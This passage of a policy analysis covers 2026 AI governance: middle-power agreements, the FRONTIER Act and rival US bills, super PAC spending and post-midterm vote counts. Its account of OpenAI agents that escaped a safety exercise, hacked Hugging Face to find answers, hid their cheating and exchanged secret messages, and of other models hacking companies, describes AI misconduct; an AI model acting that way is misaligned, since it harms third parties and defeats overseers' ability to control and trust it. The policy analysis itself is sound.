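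This is good evidence that willing states can bind American companies without American consent, as in the last row of the invented example. In February 2025, Leicht thought that even comprehensive laws outside the main AI jurisdictions were unlikely to change what developers did, given the companies' power and Washington's support for them. The European duties show that he was too pessimistic about getting companies to sign up, but signing up doesn't prove that a company has become more careful.

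Rules tied to a market work best on products that a company wants to sell there, and much less well on models that it is still testing or uses only internally. Models can cause harm during testing too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Franklin hopes that an agreement between the middle powers and China would also help safety advocates in America, who could point to Chinese restraint when told that America must race China. A president after Trump might then find it easier to join the agreement. The plan is reasonable for 2029, but it requires China to accept limits while its main competitor accepts none, and China didn't sign even the non-binding call.

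The two approaches are compatible, and Franklin recommends both stricter rules among middle powers and cooperation on incidents with everyone. So far, cooperation among willing states has produced binding duties that apply to American developers, while talks between the rivals have produced a plan to keep an AI accident from turning into a conflict between them. If willing states want to draw in the rest, they need to make staying out costly, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. That would be harder with AI, because most willing states buy their best models from American companies, so restricting trade would cut off their own supply.

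## From cross-party agreement to federal law

The hotline with Beijing depends on the US government hearing about AI incidents. Since July 2026, members of both parties have sponsored a bill that would require developers to report them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet by early December Congress had passed no law that binds the developers of frontier models.

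### Three bills with different aims

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a testing bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is ten months older than the FRONTIER Act. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, is the strictest.

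| | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | A Republican and a Democrat | A Republican and a Democrat | An independent who sits with the Democrats, and a Democrat |
| Introduced | 23 July 2026 | 29 September 2025 | 23 and 24 September 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ | At least 10²⁵ |
| Main duties | Publish safety plans, report incidents, pay for outside audits | Join a federal testing programme and hand over code and weights on request | Pause advanced development until a new department has rules, and never build superintelligence |
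| Power to stop a model | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Only if the developer stays out of the programme | The new department |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
| State law | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary |
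| Latest status | In committee, with Trahan redrafting | In committee | In committee in both chambers |

The FRONTIER Act's duties grow with the size of the developer. Any company that has trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would also need a public safety framework and an annual outside audit of whether they followed it. Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a government-licensed inspector to judge whether the framework was good enough. This goes well beyond California's SB 53, which lost its audit requirement before it passed.

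The inspector would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass, although many people would refuse to accept a 1% chance of a disaster that size. The act sets no fine for failing this test, but a developer would have to describe its corrective action and publish a summary of the findings, and later regulations could require more.

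The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new ones. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. These limits resemble one of the concessions Brad Carson had suggested to sceptics. They would make it harder to repeat the unexplained shutdown of Anthropic's Fable in June, though officials might still restrict a model for a different reason, such as keeping it away from foreign users.

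The act would override state law on a few subjects. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development in general, but only for three years. The version Obernolte introduced covers fewer subjects but has no time limit.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft's preemption clause, came to support the bill. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, Trahan's office quotes the group's argument that frontier models need binding rules. ARI was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill lets members of the public report safety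 incidents confidentially, but this doesn't cover violations that cause no incident.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to join the Energy Department's testing programme before releasing a model, but the model wouldn't have to pass the tests. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legislators who doubt the danger could vote for the bill as a way to find out whether it is real, though those already convinced would have to win a second vote later.

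Sanders and Casar's bill would pause development before the detailed rules were written. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems during the pause, or release any they had not already released. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so a president who opposed those rules could prolong it by not filling posts. The definition of superintelligence will also cause disputes. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably describe models already on sale. The bill's own wording, as The Standard describes it, is narrower and covers AI that surpasses people in most fields.

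### From the Hugging Face incident to the September warnings

In July 2026 the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, while admitting to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

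Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was probably referring to this incident when she helped introduce the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. She said an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, and that such incidents shouldn't stay "behind closed doors" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

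The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a serious incident, even if nobody is hurt. But the 72-hour reporting period would have started only when the company had enough facts to recognise what had happened. The report would have been confidential. The government would publish only anonymous totals once a year, although state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports.

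Over the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their models had hacked other companies too. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. About a week later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave a televised warning. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk around that time.

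Legislators responded quickly, mostly by promoting bills they had already written. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that the hacking incidents had removed any remaining doubt about what AI agents could do. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted a bill requiring companies to build a "kill switch" into powerful models. At the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September, Trahan said that her bill should be only a start, and that it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, instead of hiding it among the security agencies.

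Republican leaders had little interest in moving fast. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had plenty of power over the companies. Roll Call reported that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on his own AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would advance. His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect a vote on any AI measure. Several senators said that their party's policy lunch on 15 September had not covered AI regulation in depth.

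Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill-switch bill immediately by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. His version would give companies control of the switch, while Lieu and Moran's would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Kennedy as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably until January. The House then left for a six-week recess, and at the end of the month Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

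### Why a crisis makes influence hard to trace

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that exposes a danger. The public and politicians learn of the danger at about the same time, and people with a proposal ready can present it as the answer. The Hugging Face incident is a clear example. Coxon's resignation is a weaker one, because it revealed an insider's beliefs rather than a new harm, but it had much the same effect on Congress.

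These events make it hard to tell what an alliance achieved. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors in July and 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's cross-party appeal could explain the six new cosponsors, but so could other events in those months: more hacking disclosures, the employees' warnings or an election in which AI mattered to many voters.

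A better test would compare the FRONTIER Act with similar AI bills that had narrower support. If those bills gained four cosponsors on average over the same months, the alliance might explain two of the FRONTIER Act's six. This estimate would assume the bills were alike in other ways, such as how much they required of companies.

The incident may also have created the alliance. A Republican who had ignored AI until July could have joined a bipartisan bill because the incident alarmed her and that bill was the obvious one to join. The incident would then have produced the bill's broader support, and campaigners who cited that support as the cause would have the order backwards.

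Advocates can still deserve credit for preparing. Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft on 4 June, weeks before the public heard about the OpenAI agents, so the incident can't be why the bill existed. It may be why more legislators wanted to read it. A law can need both an early draft and a crisis, and then it isn't useful to ask which one caused it.

Solender argues that the parties now work together most often in crises. His examples are the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the Capitol riot and during the pandemic. They show that cross-party laws are possible, but he doesn't count the crises after which Congress passed nothing. September 2026 is so far an example, with a frightening incident, insiders' warnings and several bipartisan bills, none of which Congress has passed.

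### Super PACs and the midterm elections

Both sides of the dispute also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 to help candidates of either party who favour light regulation. A super PAC can raise unlimited money to support or attack candidates, but can't give it to a candidate's campaign. Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one for California and one for other states.

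Two former members of Congress, Carson (a Democrat) and Chris Stewart (a Republican), built the opposing side. In *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, Urwin describes two super PACs for candidates who want stricter rules and a non-profit called Public First. By February 2026 Anthropic had given Public First $20 million. The non-profit doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced its gift.

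Public First Action later launched a $15 million campaign for Republicans who had supported AI guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that the campaign began with more than $7 million in advertising and featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. Hawley's seat was not up for election until 2030, so the campaign must have had a purpose beyond winning seats in 2026, probably to show other Republicans that they would have help if they supported AI rules.

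Some of the candidates who wanted tougher rules won. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. Michigan elected Abdul El-Sayed to the Senate and William Lawrence to the House. El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence, and Lawrence campaigned mainly against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Valerie Foushee, with help from Carson's side, narrowly won her North Carolina primary against a candidate Sanders had endorsed.

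These victories don't by themselves show that political money worked, because funds tend to support candidates who are likely to win anyway. Suppose a fund backs 20 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning, and its advertising raises each chance to 92%. The expected number of victories rises from 18 to 18.4. Chance alone would typically move the total by more than one seat in either direction, so nobody could detect the fund's contribution from its record of wins.

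These candidates also had other advantages. Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for years, and Democrats did well almost everywhere in November. Foushee's race was close enough that outside money could have decided it, but so could many other things. The safety movement's money in that race also went against the candidate backed by the Senate's most prominent supporter of a superintelligence ban, so Foushee's victory isn't straightforward evidence of support for stricter rules.

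The money may also influence legislators in ways that don't show up in election results. A legislator who saw Leading the Future attack a colleague might quietly drop an AI bill, even if the colleague won. Likewise, Public First Action's advertisements about Hawley would have succeeded if they encouraged another Republican to join his bill. Researchers could look for these effects by comparing how legislators' sponsorship of bills changed after the spending with how it changed among similar legislators whom no fund had targeted.

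Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in the election. Those measures suggest that many people were thinking about local data centres, which a law on catastrophic risk would not restrict, so the election was not a simple vote for frontier safety either.

### The votes needed from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers. A count by Lau and colleagues on 1 December gives them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three of the 435 seats undecided. Democrats will hold the Senate 56 to 44. The number of Republican votes needed is the total required minus the Democratic seats, plus any Democrats who vote no. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

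| Step | Votes required | Democratic seats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

Democrats would need 31 House Republicans to override a veto, or 28 if they won all three remaining seats. In the Senate, they would need far fewer Republicans than the 13 and 20 they needed in 2025. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is also due to become speaker in January, so a bill's supporters will no longer need Mike Johnson's permission for a House vote.

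Winning over four Republican senators is a realistic target, but the four who turned against the ban on state AI laws in 2025 would not necessarily support the same bill. They agreed on removing one provision, and Marsha Blackburn has since run for governor of Tennessee. Hawley and Kennedy both want a frontier safety law, but Hawley wants federal testing and Kennedy wants a switch that companies control.

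Some Democrats are also likely to oppose the pause in Sanders' bill, since Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked Sanders' earlier data-centre bill within hours. If ten Democratic senators rejected the pause, its supporters would need 14 Republicans to end a filibuster and 21 to override a veto.

Trump's veto is a bigger obstacle than the filibuster. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, or put safety rules into a budget bill, which needs only 51 votes, though the Byrd rule would probably exclude them. Trump could veto the bill in either case. A frontier safety law therefore needs either his signature or enough Republican votes in both chambers to override his veto. Supporters might get his signature by attaching the rules to something he wants, as the sponsors of the chip controls tried to do with the defence bill.

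### Whether to write the bill with Republicans

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican partner, Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create its own successors largely without people.

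Her partnership with Obernolte drew criticism within her own party. In June the co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the original draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that state legislators in Massachusetts warned her that the plan could weaken their consumer protections. The article also predicts that if Democrats won the House, they would probably promote their own framework instead of her bipartisan deal.

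Keeping Obernolte would do little to overcome a veto. At least three of the FRONTIER Act's 11 cosponsors in November were Democrats, so at most nine Republicans, including Obernolte, had sponsored or cosponsored it. Even if all nine returned in January and voted to override Trump, supporters could need another 22 Republicans. Obernolte's help matters much more if it makes Trump more likely to sign, and the White House did ask in March for a national standard to replace state rules.

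Preemption may not attract Republicans, though. In June, 104 Democratic and 98 Republican state legislators signed the letter against it. A federal minimum that lets states go further might therefore lose the support of Obernolte and some companies but appeal to Republicans who care about states' rights. It would also do Democrats less political harm in their home states. They will hold 30 governorships after November's elections, so they have more to lose from preemption than they did in June.

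A one-party bill has risks of its own. Republicans could treat it as a Democratic project, as they did with Biden's executive order, and a later Republican Congress would have less reason to keep it. The bill could also pass the House and fail in the Senate, leaving only a record of who voted no. That record might help in the 2028 elections, but the failed bill wouldn't require developers to test their models in 2027.

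There is more room for a deal on substance than the dispute over state law suggests. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Liccardo wants Congress to pass Obernolte's bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats could align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers subjects such as children and electricity prices. That might make a bill easier for Trump to sign, but it would also bring other disputes into the negotiations.

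House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write bills. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they intend to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. If that works, Congress could respond to the next focusing event with better information than it had for the last one.

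But a caucus is a voluntary group and can't send a bill to the floor. Committees do that, and some of their incoming leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take work away from them. In October, Jeffries had not ruled out such a panel. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't taken a position on one.

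Democrats could start with Trahan's stricter version in the House, where they need no Republican votes, and save preemption as a concession for the Senate. Conceding it at the start would anger the state legislators and many Democrats before Trump had offered anything in return. If he offered to sign a bill requiring audits and incident reports in exchange for a single national standard, the sponsors would have to decide whether those rules were strong enough to replace what California and New York already require.
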